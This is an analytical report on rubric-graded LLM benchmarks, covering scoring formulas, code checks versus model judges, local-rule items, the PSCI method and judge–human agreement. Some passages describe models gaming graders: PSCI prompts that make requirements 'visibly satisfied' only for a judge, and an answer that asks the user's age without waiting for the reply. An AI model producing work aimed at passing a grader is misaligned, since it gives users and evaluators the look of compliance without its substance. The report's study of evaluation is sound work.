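The choice of formula changes how far apart the models look. GPT-5.1 met about 10% more rubric items than Qwen3.5-27B but solved 60% more tasks.

Even the share of items met can be calculated in two ways. GPT-5.1 met 76.0% of all the items in the benchmark, but its average share per task was 71.9%. A task with 75 items has five times as much influence on the first figure as a task with 15, while all tasks count equally in the second.

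GPT-5.1 failed 281 tasks, or 14.8% of the benchmark, by exactly one item. If the judge was wrong about that item in a tenth of these tasks, correcting the errors would add 28 solved tasks and raise the rate from 22.6% to 24.0%, a larger difference than the gap between GPT-5.2 and o3 in the original results. The ranking might not change, though, because the same judge probably made similar mistakes with the other models. Correcting wrong acceptances would lower the rate. GPT-5.1 solved about 428 tasks, and if one in 15 of them passed by mistake, the two corrections would roughly cancel.

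Zhong and colleagues describe most failures as near misses, but their figures give this only limited support. GPT-5.1 failed about 1,471 tasks, and in 281 of them (19%) it missed just one item. It missed roughly 7,600 items across all the failed tasks, an average of about five per task, or about six without the single misses. Many of these answers had several faults, at least according to the judge. Zhong and colleagues also found that about three-quarters of the single missed items concern local requirements, such as format or order, rather than facts.

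Jin and colleagues report a similar spread for Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model that solved 9.6% of the tasks. Of its failures, 48.3% missed at most three items and 72.6% missed at most five. Whether missing three items is a near miss depends on how many items the rubric has, since missing three out of 50 is very different from missing three out of five.

### Why the solving rate is not even lower

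GPT-5.1 solved more than 20 times as many tasks as it would have if its success on each rubric item were independent of the others. It met 76% of items, and the average rubric has 16.6 items, so its chance of meeting them all would have been 0.76 to the power of 16.6, or about 1%. To match its actual solving rate with independent items, it would have needed to meet about 91% of them.

Some of the difference comes from short rubrics, which are easier to complete and raise the average. But most of it probably arises because items in the same task are met or missed together, which concentrates the misses in some tasks and leaves others with none. A model that interprets a rulebook correctly can meet most of the items about it, while one that misinterprets the central rule may miss many at once. In the earlier example of the missing dairy-free recipe, a single decision caused 11 items to fail.

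Zhong and colleagues' averages show the same pattern. A solved task is by definition one where the model met 100% of the items, so GPT-5.1's average of 71.9% over all tasks means that it met an average of about 64% of the items in each task it failed. Procedural tasks have about five more rubric items on average than rule-system tasks, yet GPT-5.1 solved 21.1% of the procedural tasks and 23.2% of the rule-system tasks. If the items were independent, its solve rate on procedural tasks should have been only about a third of its rate on rule-system tasks.

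When 16 items depend on the same decision, a model's results on them are not independent. The benchmark's 31,607 items therefore provide much less evidence than the same number of independent items would, and a confidence interval that treated each item as a separate observation would be too narrow.

### When code can replace the judge

A *code check* is a program that tests a requirement without a judge. It gives the same result every time and takes almost no compute, but it only works when the answer contains something definite to check. In the library task, a program could search the answer for "60 cents", but it would also accept the wrong answer "The member owes 80 cents, not 60 cents". If the task required the model to put the amount in a separate field, comparing that field with the correct amount would be enough.

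Dou and colleagues chose a judge for *CL-bench* because many of its tasks have several correct solutions or answers that fixed rules can't verify reliably. Even when code can't verify a whole task, it could still check some of the rubric items. A program can check whether a summary has exactly ten points, test whether a reply is valid JSON, or run EZ Lang code if someone builds an interpreter. For the drone plan, it could compare every command with the documented list and confirm that the airspace request comes before the launch.

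Agents offer more opportunities for checking by code because they act through software tools, which leave a log. *SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents follow standard operating procedures, the written instructions that an organisation's staff must follow. The benchmark has 167 tools, seven areas of customer service and more than 900 test cases. Each procedure is written both as text for the agent to read and as code that checks whether the agent followed it.

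Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentOrca*, the first version of the benchmark, describe how the checking works. An agent at a driver-licensing office may book a driving test only if the applicant is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test. Code then checks three things:

- whether the conditions for each action were true when the agent took it;
- whether the final database matches the one that a correct program produces;
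- whether the agent carried out the required checks before it acted.

A run must pass all three checks. The last is meant to catch lucky guesses. If an agent books a test without looking up the applicant's record, and the applicant happens to qualify, the run fails even though the booking and the database are both correct.

The code can also accept different methods when the procedure allows them. For example, a customer may prove their identity with either a password or a social security number. The researchers vary which conditions are true, so some cases require the agent to act and others require it to refuse. An agent that approves every request would fail the cases that require refusal.

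HANDBOOK.md, which Surge AI presents alongside its tax benchmark *DAYJOB*, has a similar setting. It tests whether agents follow long corporate policies in five areas of business, and each task has its own working environment with tools. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 52.3%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 47.7%. Code could check whether an agent obtained an approval before making a payment, but it would be much harder to check with code whether the agent's email explained the policy accurately to a colleague.

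### What code misses

*CXBENCH* scores the same runs with both code and a judge, which gives some idea of how much each catches. Yu and colleagues gave seven models 120 customer-service tasks in banking, insurance, healthcare, telecommunications, utilities and government benefits. They scored whether the agent got the right result separately from whether it followed the required process.

A banking rule shows why the two can differ. If a bank requires written confirmation of an error that a customer reports orally, US Regulation E obliges it to tell the customer so and give them the address to send it to. Two agents could file identical disputes even though only one gave the customer this information.

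The benchmark has 53 "hard rules" that run as code. They check the order of events, whether the agent had permission to use a tool, and whether the details it submitted match those the customer confirmed. A judge reads the conversation to check requirements that depend on meaning, such as whether a disclosure contains the right information or whether the agent made a promise it couldn't support. A run must pass both sets of checks to count as following the process.

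Of the 840 runs, 582 reached the right result, but only 116 of those also passed the process checks. Of the 466 that failed the process checks, 329 were rejected only by the judge, 38 only by the code checks, and 99 by both. The number of runs passing overall would have been 445 with the code checks alone and 154 with the judge alone.

The judge found most of the recorded failures, but that does not make it close to sufficient on its own. Code caught 38 runs that the judge had passed. The split also depends on which requirements the researchers assigned to code and which to the judge, and on whether the judge was right about the 329 failures it found. An expert reviewed 120 runs by one model and disagreed with the judge on four of the 87 runs it had failed and ten of the 33 it had passed, which suggests that the judge was more often too lenient than too strict. Its accuracy on new runs could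 well be lower, because the researchers had used these same runs to refine it and only one expert labelled them.

Code checks have their own problems, because a program can perfectly enforce a questionable rule. One hard rule for insurance requires the agent to read a policy summary before checking whether the caller has authority to report a claim. Yu and colleagues took this order from a company workflow, and the regulations don't prescribe it. Agents broke the rule in 47 of the 466 runs that had a correct result but a faulty process. Without the rule, Qwen3.6-plus would have had 24 fully successful runs instead of 18.

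Another comparison shows that a check that doesn't fit the task can distort the score. Normally, the *CXBENCH* software submits a request after the customer confirms it, and the agent may not submit anything itself. When the researchers tested GPT-5.4 in a mode that gave the agent the submission tools, its fully successful runs fell from 25 out of 120 to one. But the scoring still included checks designed for the normal mode, including a ban on direct submission. Once the researchers removed those checks, the number rose to 22, and chance could easily explain the remaining difference.

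Code is the better choice when a requirement has an exact definition and the evidence is in a fixed format or log. For example, a program can confirm that a warning came before a payment, but a person or a model has to read the warning to judge whether it is clear enough for the customer. Code also can't reliably test whether an explanation makes sense, or whether an exception is reasonable in circumstances that the programmer didn't foresee.

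### When one missed item should fail an answer

The case for all-or-nothing scoring is strongest when a single omission makes the whole result unusable. A 20-step delivery plan that is perfect except that it never requests airspace clearance meets 95% of the items, but the operator can't legally fly it. Similarly, an agent's work on a bank dispute is unusable if it does everything except give the customer a notice required by law.

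The share of items met can also hide how often a model produces a usable answer. Suppose one model meets 19 of 20 items in every task, and another meets all 20 in 95% of tasks and none in the rest. Both meet 95% of items overall. But if every item is essential, only the second model ever produces a usable answer, and the solving rates of 0% and 95% reflect this.

This argument depends on the items being essential, and many *CL-bench* items are not. The Wingspan answer had a correct four-turn plan but lost items for a missing restatement and an opening phrase. Under all-or-nothing scoring, either fault fails the answer just as a missing safety command would. Partial credit is a useful measure of the work left when someone reviews the answer as a draft and can add a missing line in a minute. It is less useful when an agent acts on the answer unsupervised, because the agent may not get a chance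 to fix it.

A benchmark can combine the two approaches by requiring every essential item and giving partial credit for the rest. *FinEvo-Bench* does something similar by counting compliance breaches separately from the quality score. Requiring fewer items also makes judge errors less likely to fail a correct answer. If only four of 20 items are essential, a judge that wrongly rejects 1% of met items would pass 96% of correct answers, compared with 82% if all 20 were required. At a 5% error rate, it would pass 81% with four required items and 36% with 20.

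## What rubric items test: form, rules or content

To require only the essential items, a benchmark's designers must first decide which items those are. Zhong and colleagues offer a starting point by sorting the items in *CL-bench* (31,592 by their count) according to what decides the verdict. An item tests *content* if the verdict depends on what the answer states. It tests a *local rule* (they call this a "specification") if, with the stated facts held fixed, the verdict depends on whether the answer follows a rule in the supplied material. The rule may concern form, procedure, checking or a required action.

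Their example is a task about an event log. One item tests whether the answer identifies event 4072 as the anomaly. This item tests content, because any wording will do. The documentation requires the exact flag `Sequence_Gap_Warning` whenever the log skips a reserved event number. An answer that reports the gap but labels it "missing_id" is factually correct but fails the item about the flag. Some items mix the two kinds, such as one that requires a summary table of all anomalies with their timestamps.

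### How the sorting worked

Two classifiers labelled the items independently. One was GPT-5.1, which received each item with the full task context. The other was a rule-based program that looked for clues such as "must include", "format as" or a reference to a data format, and could leave an item unlabelled. An item counted as content or as a local rule only if both classifiers gave it that label. All other items went into an ambiguous group.

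| Group | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Local rules | about 17,500 | 55.4% |
| Content | about 7,140 | 22.6% |
| Ambiguous | about 6,950 | 22.0% |

Three annotators with PhD-level training then labelled 300 randomly chosen items without seeing the automatic labels. Where the classifiers had agreed on a label, the annotators' majority verdict matched it more than 90% of the time. Even if every item in the ambiguous group tested content, local rules would still make up 55% of the benchmark.

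The boundary between rules and content is less certain than the counts, especially in rule-system tasks, where most of the content is applying the supplied rules correctly. For example, the library item about Sunday tests whether the answer leaves that day out of the count. Leaving it out follows Rule 5 but also changes the amount the answer states. Readers who take "local rule" to mean headings and bullet points will therefore misread the 55.4%.

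### What the local rules cover

Zhong and colleagues divide the local rules into eight types and report how often GPT-5.1 met each one:

| Type of local rule | Items | Met by GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation and edge cases | 7,508 | 81.0% |
| Exclusions and prohibitions | 2,573 | 80.1% |
| Order or sequence | 2,205 | 68.4% |
| Data format or structure | 1,663 | 78.4% |
| Reliance on the given sources | 1,085 | 79.1% |
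| Coverage or completeness | 805 | 65.9% |
| Exact phrases | 525 | 66.4% |
| Role, tone and style | 210 | 59.1% |

The types add up to 16,574 items, which leaves roughly 930 local rules without a published type.

Validation and edge cases are by far the largest type. Order, data format, exact phrases and tone are the closest to pure form, and together they make up 4,603 items, about 15% of the benchmark. Some of these items test more than form, since a safety check is useless if it comes after the launch. The 15% also leaves out some prohibitions that concern only form, such as the ban on bullet points in the Wingspan task. It is therefore a rough guide to how much of the benchmark tests form, and could be too high or too low.

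Among the tasks that GPT-5.1 failed by exactly one item, 75.3% of the missed items were local rules. This figure doesn't represent the model's failures as a whole, because single-miss tasks are fewer than a fifth of them and aren't typical. Misreading a central rule usually leads to several missed items, so isolated requirements are much more likely to be the only miss. Local rules also aren't always cosmetic. The airspace request in the drone task is vital, and it fits the definition of a local rule because it is a required action from the documentation.

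GPT-5.1 met local rules slightly more often than content items (76.7% against 73.4%), but local rules made up about 54% of the items it missed, or 68% excluding the ambiguous items. The four types closest to form accounted for only about 1,320 of its roughly 7,600 missed items, or 17%. Those misses are still enough to fail many tasks under all-or-nothing scoring, but the published figures don't show how many tasks failed on form alone.

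Jin and colleagues sorted the items differently and tested a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, with a different judge. They also found that form was not the main weakness. The model missed 31.9% of items on calculation, verification and standards, 26.0% of those on format and wording, and 20.4% of those on conditional rules.

### Where the rules come from

An exact flag or a fixed order of sections could simply be the rubric writer's taste. To test this, Zhong and colleagues looked for the source of each local-rule item in the task and its context:

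| Source of the requirement | Share of local-rule items |
|---|---|
| The context states it outright | 71.6% |
| A validation procedure or data format implies it | 21.1% |
| A worked example or repeated convention implies it | 2.8% |
| The item is too short to judge | 4.1% |
| No source in the task or context | 0.4% |

The first three rows add up to 95.5%. Three annotators checked a sample of 100 items each and found sources at least as often as the automatic procedure did.

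Yet only 23.3% of the local rules can be inferred from the user's question. Knowing the rest requires reading the manual. Many jobs work this way. A manager who asks an employee to log anomalies doesn't repeat the logging manual, but the employee is still responsible for including the flags it requires.

This mostly rebuts the criticism that graders invented the rules, but it doesn't show that the items represent the rules fairly or that the rules matter.

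A document can cover a topic without requiring a response to mention it. The fantasy board game's rules cover area attacks, for example, but the task was only to write a short summary. An annotator would find a source for the area-attack item when looking for the topic, but not when looking for a requirement to mention it. The 0.4% rate seems low compared with the unrequested requirements in the 16 cases that Dou and colleagues published, but those cases are not a random sample, and some of the doubtful items in them test content.

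### Listing the rules before answering

Models may miss local rules because the rules are scattered through long documents. Zhong and colleagues built PSCI, a method of listing, drafting, checking and repairing, to test whether collecting the rules first helps.

The method raised GPT-5.1's solving rate from 22.6% to 28.1%, Gemini 3 Pro's by 6.2 percentage points, and Qwen3.5-27B's by 5.3. GPT-5.1 improved much more on procedural tasks, from 21.1% to 29.2%, than on rule-system tasks, from 23.2% to 25.2%. Perhaps a model needs little more than a list of steps to carry out a procedure, but must still work out what a list of rules implies. The method generates nearly five times as much text as a single answer and takes about three times as long.

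Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain. Taking a majority vote over several answers used slightly more text and solved 24.1%. Checking and repairing a draft without a list of rules solved 24.3%, while the list alone solved 26.1%. With a list from a different task, the rate fell to 19.8%, below that of the plain model. The timing of the list also mattered. When the model wrote its answer before listing the rules and making repairs, it solved 23.7%.

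GPT-5.1 had trouble applying the rules as well as finding them. Of the items it still missed with PSCI, 83% were at least partly covered by its own list of rules.

### Better work or better rubric-matching?

PSCI probably improves the work itself. The model never sees the rubric for the task, so it has to find the requirements in the same documents that a human worker would use. With PSCI, GPT-5.1 also met 77.5% of content items, up from 73.4%, and 82.1% of local-rule items, up from 76.7%.

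ContextGuard, a similar method from Jin and colleagues, has the model mark which parts of a draft are already right and protect them during revision. It raised Qwen3.5-4B's solving rate from 9.6% to 13.9%. The miss rate fell by 2.2 points for calculation and verification and by 2.4 points for format and wording, so the improvement wasn't limited to presentation.

But the PSCI prompts are plainly written with a grader in mind. The model must list requirements that a strict grader could check directly. When checking an answer, it must find a quotation or close paraphrase for each requirement and give no credit for anything merely implied. It then ranks its proposed edits by "expected strict-rubric impact" and, under the repair prompt, must make weak requirements "visibly satisfied". Some of this also helps readers, who may miss a warning that is only implied, but some of it could produce sentences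 whose only use is to satisfy a judge.

The model also receives ten rubric-style examples from other tasks, which show what graders tend to look for. Without these examples, GPT-5.1 solved 26.67% of tasks, so about three-quarters of the gain remained.

The difference the examples made may even be due to chance. Zhong and colleagues describe runs on the full benchmark, but 26.67% is 80 tasks out of 300. The solving rates of all twelve existing methods they compared with PSCI also equal a whole number of tasks out of 300. If these runs used a sample of that size, each rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a gap of 1.5 points is weak evidence of a real difference.

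Zhong and colleagues also had three human annotators check the gains on 100 tasks where the judge had failed the plain answer and passed the PSCI answer. The annotators saw both answers in random order. By majority vote, they preferred the PSCI answer in 96 cases and confirmed the change from fail to pass in 92.

The audit can't establish the researchers' conclusion that the gains are not merely due to more rubric-like text, because the annotators were given the rubric and told to judge by it. They would have preferred an answer that satisfied more items even if the additions were worthless to the user. The audit is good evidence that the judge applied these rubrics correctly. It left out tasks that went from pass to fail, so it doesn't show whether PSCI also spoiled some good answers.

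A rowing task gives clearer evidence of better work. The model has to calculate how well a crew rows in time, using a formula from the supplied document:

score = 100 − 0.5 × average timing gap − 0.3 × variation in the gaps − 5 × number of badly mistimed seats

With PSCI, GPT-5.1 found an average gap of 15.9 milliseconds, a variation of 1.3 and no badly mistimed seats, which gives a score of about 92. The document deducts efficiency only for scores below 90, so the crew loses no time. The plain answer gave a score of 87 and a loss of 3.2 seconds over a two-kilometre race, so a coach who trusted it might try to fix a problem the crew doesn't have.

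Zhong and colleagues present this as a failure to follow the local definition of a valid calculation and blame the missed threshold. But 87 is below 90, so the threshold would not have prevented the loss. The wrong score, which most people would call a content mistake, is enough to explain the error.

A manufacturing task is harder to interpret. The model must plan the assembly of a unit according to a 12-step workflow. The plain answer gave the correct tightening force and included the mandatory spin test by hand, but it met only 10 of the 19 items. It listed placing a spacer as a separate step, which moved every later step down by one, so it failed the items that require fastening as Step 7 and the spin test as Step 8. The PSCI answer put the spacer in the housing step and met all 19 items. With either plan, a mechanic would handle the spacer, the fastening and the spin test in much the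 same way and in the same order.

The plain answer also missed an instruction that does affect the work. The workshop's rule is to use the next size up and apply extra torque if the right wrench is missing, but the answer left out the extra torque. Rewarding this rule is strange because an oversized wrench can slip and damage the bolt. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that PSCI may enforce local rules that are unsafe or undesirable.

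### Correct answers that failed

Dou and colleagues sorted the failures of their ten models by type of error. The share of failures with format errors ranged from 33.0% for o3 to 45.8% for Doubao 1.6. But every model misused the context in at least 60% of its failures and ignored part of it in at least 55%. One answer can contain several types of error, and each model's percentages add up to more than 150%, so we can't tell from these rates how often format alone caused a failure. Format errors can be common even in a strong model's failures. Claude Opus 4.5 had the second-best solving rate, but 40.3% of its failures included format errors, the second-highest share.

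Some answers in the published cases were right on the main point. In the task about an electron in a magnetic field, GPT-5.2 found the correct angle of 27.0 degrees. According to Dou and colleagues, it failed because it didn't explain why it assumed the field pointed along the z-axis and didn't state the units of the position data.

The units don't affect the result, because the angle depends on the ratio of two speeds and any common unit cancels out. The answer also gave both speeds in metres per second. The complaint about the missing explanation is fairer, since the angle would be different if the field pointed another way and the system prompt asks for a brief rationale. Still, the data support the assumed direction, and a physicist could quickly confirm it by checking that the electron moves along that axis at a constant speed.

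Missing content can be just as unimportant. In another task, the user asked which species will die out within ten years, based on a chapter about wildlife monitoring in Hawaii. Gemini 3 Pro correctly replied that the chapter can't support such a prediction, and it listed the groups of species that nobody monitors systematically. It failed because it didn't mention obstacles such as a lack of money and trained staff, or explain how poor monitoring hampers conservation, though the user had asked about neither. Sorting items into content and local rules is not enough to find the essential ones, because both groups contain items that hardly matter.

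In other cases, a format error accompanies a more serious fault. GPT-5.2 was asked to sort a game studio's documents into a table for a new project manager. It wrote a text outline instead, which might have been harmless, but it also left out several documents. Classifying this answer as a format error would be accurate but would understate the failure.

### When following a rule is part of the work

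Zhong and colleagues consider an answer wrong if it identifies the gap in the event log but leaves out the flag. This view is most convincing when other people or programs depend on the work. If software scans the log for `Sequence_Gap_Warning`, writing "missing_id" instead will not trigger an alarm, even if the model correctly identified the gap.

The order of items can serve a purpose even when it looks like a formality. *Tasks over Application Manuals* (Soni, Murtaza and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who enters hospital for chemotherapy. The medical coding guidelines require the code for the chemotherapy visit to come before the code for the cancer. The first code identifies the main reason for the stay, so swapping the two changes what the record means.

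The opposing view is that a rubric item often checks for a visible sign of good work, which a response can show without doing the work. In one *CL-bench* task, for example, the system prompt for the fitness assistant SpartanAI forbids advice to anyone under 18 and requires it to confirm the user's age first. The user wants to get on a netball team and plans to ask their mum to buy weight-loss medication, so they may well be a child. Gemini 3 Pro asked the user to confirm their age but gave nutritional advice in the same message.

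One item requires the answer to ask for the user's age. Gemini met it, but the question served no purpose because the model didn't wait for a reply. The rubric caught the problem only because a separate item forbids advice before the user has confirmed their age. A drone plan could also put the airspace command after the launch and still satisfy an item that only checks whether the command is present. Medical examiners have long worried about the same problem with checklists, and a judge that credits surface matches makes it worse.

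One way to avoid the problem is to ignore the visible steps and score only the result. Soni and colleagues do this for two kinds of work governed by long manuals. The model assigns diagnosis codes to 1,000 hospital cases, using a manual of more than 3,000 pages, and calculates the offence level for 200 US federal criminal cases. An answer counts only if the whole set of codes, or the offence level, is exactly right. The best of several setups with GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored 1% on the medical cases and 15.5% on the criminal ones.

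A missing heading or an unfriendly tone cannot explain these scores. Long rule-governed tasks seem to have been hard for models of that generation even without any items on form, so form is less likely to explain most of the failures in *CL-bench*. However, the tasks are very different, and an exact match on a long set of codes is itself a severe standard.

Scoring only the result has other drawbacks. Two mistakes in a sentencing calculation can cancel out and leave the right offence level. The main medical score doesn't depend on the order of the codes, although Soni and colleagues report separately how often the first code is right. The method also requires a single correct output, which a delivery plan or an explanation for a beginner doesn't have.

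For tasks like these, a more practical test is to ask of each item: would a competent practitioner reject the work for this miss alone? Here is how it might apply to the cases above:

| What the answer missed | Would a practitioner reject it for this alone? |
|---|---|
| The airspace request for the drone | Yes, because the flight would be illegal |
| Waiting for the user's age before giving advice | Yes, because the user may be a child |
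| The correct rowing score | Yes, because the coach would draw the wrong conclusion |
| The exact flag in the event log | Yes if software reads the log, perhaps not if a person does |
| The spin test as Step 8 instead of Step 9 | No, unless other documents refer to the step numbers |
| The reasons for poor wildlife monitoring | No, because the user didn't ask for them |
| The units of the electron's position | No, because they don't affect the angle |

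These verdicts are only illustrative, and people who do the work might overturn some of them. Reviewers also need to know who or what will use the answer before they decide, because the verdict can depend on it, as with the event log.

The 281 tasks that GPT-5.1 failed by one item would suit this test well, because reviewers would have only one miss to consider in each. Practitioners who hadn't written the rubrics could read the answer and the source document, learn which requirement the judge marked as missed, and decide whether they would send the work back. At least two should review each answer, to show whether they agree. If they rejected nearly all the answers, all-or-nothing scoring would look justified for these tasks. If they accepted all of them, GPT-5.1's rate of usable answers would be about 37% instead of 22.6%.

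One limit of the test is that small faults add up, so a practitioner might accept any one of six misses but reject an answer with all six. Another is that the test covers only misses, so it can't reveal cases where an answer met an item without serving its purpose, as with the question about the user's age. To find those cases, practitioners would have to review answers that passed and say which ones they would refuse to use.

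## How far people and model judges agree on rubric items

Practitioners who review the same rubric verdicts don't always agree, which limits what comparing them with a model judge can show. If one expert marks an item as met and another marks it as unmet, the judge's verdict must contradict one of them.

### How often experts disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each consisting of one rubric item applied to one answer. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of the cases. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked items as met 77.0% of the time, so two physicians would agree on about 65% of cases by chance. Kappa is therefore a little under 0.4.

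When two physicians disagree, any verdict matches one of them and contradicts the other. Even a judge that got every undisputed case right would therefore match an individual physician only about 89% of the time. The physicians matched each other 77.5% of the time, so a judge that agrees with experts as often as they agree among themselves can still have a lot of room to improve.

HealthBench reports a different measure, the F1 score. For a given verdict, such as "unmet", F1 combines the share of the grader's "unmet" verdicts that are right with the share of unmet items that the grader marks as unmet. GPT-4.1's F1 score as a judge, averaged over the "met" and "unmet" verdicts, was 0.709. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme of the conversation.

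Harsh or lenient physicians explain little of the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. A few bad items don't explain it either. The item being checked accounted for 15.8% of the variation in whether answers passed, but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Value-laden wording had a detectable but very small effect, so rewording the items might not help much.

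The clearest cause was missing information. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |

Physicians could apparently agree on whether an answer handled a contested medical question well, but they disagreed when the conversation left out facts they needed. Still, the labels for these two situations explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently. The data can't show whether they did, because no physician graded the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own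 diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Borgohain and Mariathas also attribute 81.8% of the variation in verdicts to the individual case and treat it as noise in the physicians' judgment. This overstates the noise, because their statistical model has no term for the individual answer. The 81.8% therefore also includes variation that arises because some answers are better than others.

Experts can agree much more closely when the items are more concrete. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), two practising investment bankers independently checked spreadsheets, slides and other files that AI agents had produced for 24 banking tasks. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), two groups of annotators checked research reports and the logs of coding agents, producing a test set called RuVerBench.

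| Graders | Item verdicts compared | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench physicians | 29,511 | 77.5% | just under 0.4 |
| Investment bankers | 2,464 | 92.1% | 0.82 |
| RuVerBench annotators | 2,458 | 90.4% | 0.81 |

Many of the banking items state the expected value, such as a figure within 5% of $102.1 billion, so graders have little room to disagree. The HealthBench items in this analysis are 34 general requirements that apply across many conversations, and most call for a value judgment.

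Before anyone labelled the answers, Peng and colleagues removed RuVerBench items that called for subjective preference, combined several conditions or depended on missing information. About 6% of the source items were ambiguous or impossible to verify. Some of the *CL-bench* items described earlier have these defects, such as the one that requires the syntax in documentation the judge can't see. Agreement on an unfiltered rubric would probably be lower than the RuVerBench figure.

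### What "over 90%" means for CL-bench

In one of two checks supporting their choice of GPT-5.1 as the *CL-bench* judge, Dou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen-3-Max grade answers too. Both models' raw agreement with GPT-5.1 exceeded 90%.

Suppose that two judges each pass 20 of 100 answers and agree on 90. They must then pass 15 of the same answers and fail 75 of the same answers, and each must pass five that the other fails. Chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, which gives:

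kappa = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69

This 90% agreement is reasonable, but much less impressive than it sounds. Each judge passes only three-quarters of the answers that the other passes, and a judge that failed every answer without reading it would still agree with either of them 80% of the time.

The harder the tasks, the less 90% means:

| Answers that pass | Chance agreement | Kappa at 90% agreement | Agreement if one judge fails everything |
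|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.80 | 50% |
| 20% | 68% | 0.69 | 80% |
| 12% | 79% | 0.53 | 88% |
| 10% | 82% | 0.44 | 90% |

The ten models in the original paper solved about 12% of the data analysis and simulation tasks, so the third row is realistic for that category. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example with the passes and fails of the last row swapped, so that 90% of the verdicts are passes. Kappa is again 0.44, which it calls only moderate.

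Dou and colleagues don't state whether they measured agreement by task or by item, which makes a large difference. If they counted items, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.73, because GPT-5.1 meets roughly 76% of them. But an average rubric has 16.6 items, so two judges whose disagreements were independent would agree on every item in a rubric only 17% of the time. If they counted tasks, the judges disagreed on up to a tenth of them, while GPT-5.1 led Claude Opus 4.5 by only 2.6 percentage points.

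The researchers also take the high agreement as a sign that GPT-5.1 doesn't favour its own answers, but an overall agreement rate can't rule out such a bias. If GPT-5.1 wrongly passed an extra 3% of its own answers, its agreement with the other judges on those answers would fall by only three points and could stay above 90%, yet the extra passes would account for its entire lead. Publishing each model's solving rate under each of the three judges would be more informative.

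In the second check, annotators read 100 answers alongside GPT-5.1's scores and written reasons, and assessed whether its judgments fitted the rubrics. They found the judgments accurate more than 90% of the time. But someone who has just read a plausible explanation may accept it instead of searching the answer for a missed requirement. Annotators would be safer recording their own verdicts first, as the bankers and the RuVerBench annotators did.

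The sample is also small. Getting 90 out of 100 correct is compatible with a true accuracy of about 83% to 94%. At the models' average solving rate, only about 17 of the answers would have passed, too few to estimate how often a pass is deserved.

### When one verdict is rare

*RubricAtlas* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports, had two judges check the same 989 reports. The judges agreed on 85.4% of the 81,469 item verdicts, with a kappa of 0.71.

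On negative items, which describe faults, agreement rose to 99.0% but kappa fell to 0.39. One judge reported 262 faults in 25,164 checks, and the other reported 151. Given these figures, they must have reported the same fault only about 80 times, which is about a quarter of the roughly 330 checks in which at least one judge reported a fault. The 99% agreement therefore doesn't show whether the judges can reliably spot a fault such as an invented figure.

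Rao and Callison-Burch found an extreme case when they tested a judge on answers to chemistry questions. The judge was highly accurate on an item that 93.1% of answers met, but kappa was near zero. Kappa also varied widely between questions, which an average over the whole test would have hidden. It was 0.83 for a question that asked for the errors in a flawed answer and 0.44 for one about ionisation energies.

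Kappa can look poor when the data contain too few examples of one verdict to test the judge, so the count of each verdict should accompany it.

Judges can disagree on items and still rank systems in nearly the same order. The second *RubricAtlas* judge was stricter than the first, marking 48% of items as met compared with 56%, and it scored reports 8.0 points lower on average. Scores from different judges are therefore not interchangeable. But the second judge reversed the order of only one of the 36 pairs of systems that the first had separated by more than one point.

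### Testing judges against human verdicts

Two model judges can make the same mistake, so human verdicts are a better test of a judge than another model's verdicts. For *LexRubric*, Chen and colleagues had three legal experts score six models' answers to 50 questions. The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with each expert on average on 79.4% of item verdicts, with an average kappa of 0.589. The average rubric has 19 items, so the judge and an expert would disagree on about four items per answer.

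How good a kappa of 0.589 is depends on how closely the experts agreed with one another. It would be excellent among the HealthBench physicians but disappointing among the bankers, who agreed more closely.

Agreement was again higher on rankings than on verdicts. The judge and an expert ordered 90% of model pairs the same way, an average of 1.5 reversals among 15 pairs. Three other judges each agreed with Qwen3.6-27B on the order of at least 98.7% of pairs, but this comparison was easier because most pairs were far apart. It covered all 18 models in the benchmark, whose scores ranged from 6% to 75%.

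In RuVerBench, a more detailed test, Peng and colleagues ran 18 judges on 1,615 rubric items for research reports and 843 for coding agents. For the coding items, the judge has to read the full log of an agent's work, which averages 49,400 tokens (pieces of words), compared with 7,100 for a report.

They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of two rates: the share of met items that the judge marks as met, and the share of unmet items that it marks as unmet. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50%, however rare the other verdict is. These are the results for three leading judges:

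| Type of item | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research: format | 95.6% | 95.1% | 93.6% |
| Research: numbers | 93.8% | 93.3% | 91.9% |
| Research: logic | 95.7% | 86.4% | 91.2% |
| Research: facts | 93.8% | 91.0% | 90.3% |
| Coding: requested task | 84.7% | 86.4% | 86.5% |
| Coding: planning | 83.7% | 92.6% | 82.7% |
| Coding: use of tools | 90.3% | 89.7% | 81.8% |
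| Coding: rules | 87.3% | 88.9% | 89.0% |

The best overall scores for model judges were 94.7% on research and 89.4% on coding. The two groups of human annotators averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, so the best judges were about level with individual people. The comparison somewhat favours the people because their verdicts helped determine the final labels.

Weaker judges were much less accurate on rule items than on format items. The median balanced accuracy of the 18 judges was about 94% on format items and 76% on rule items. The logs are far longer than the reports, which may explain part of the gap.

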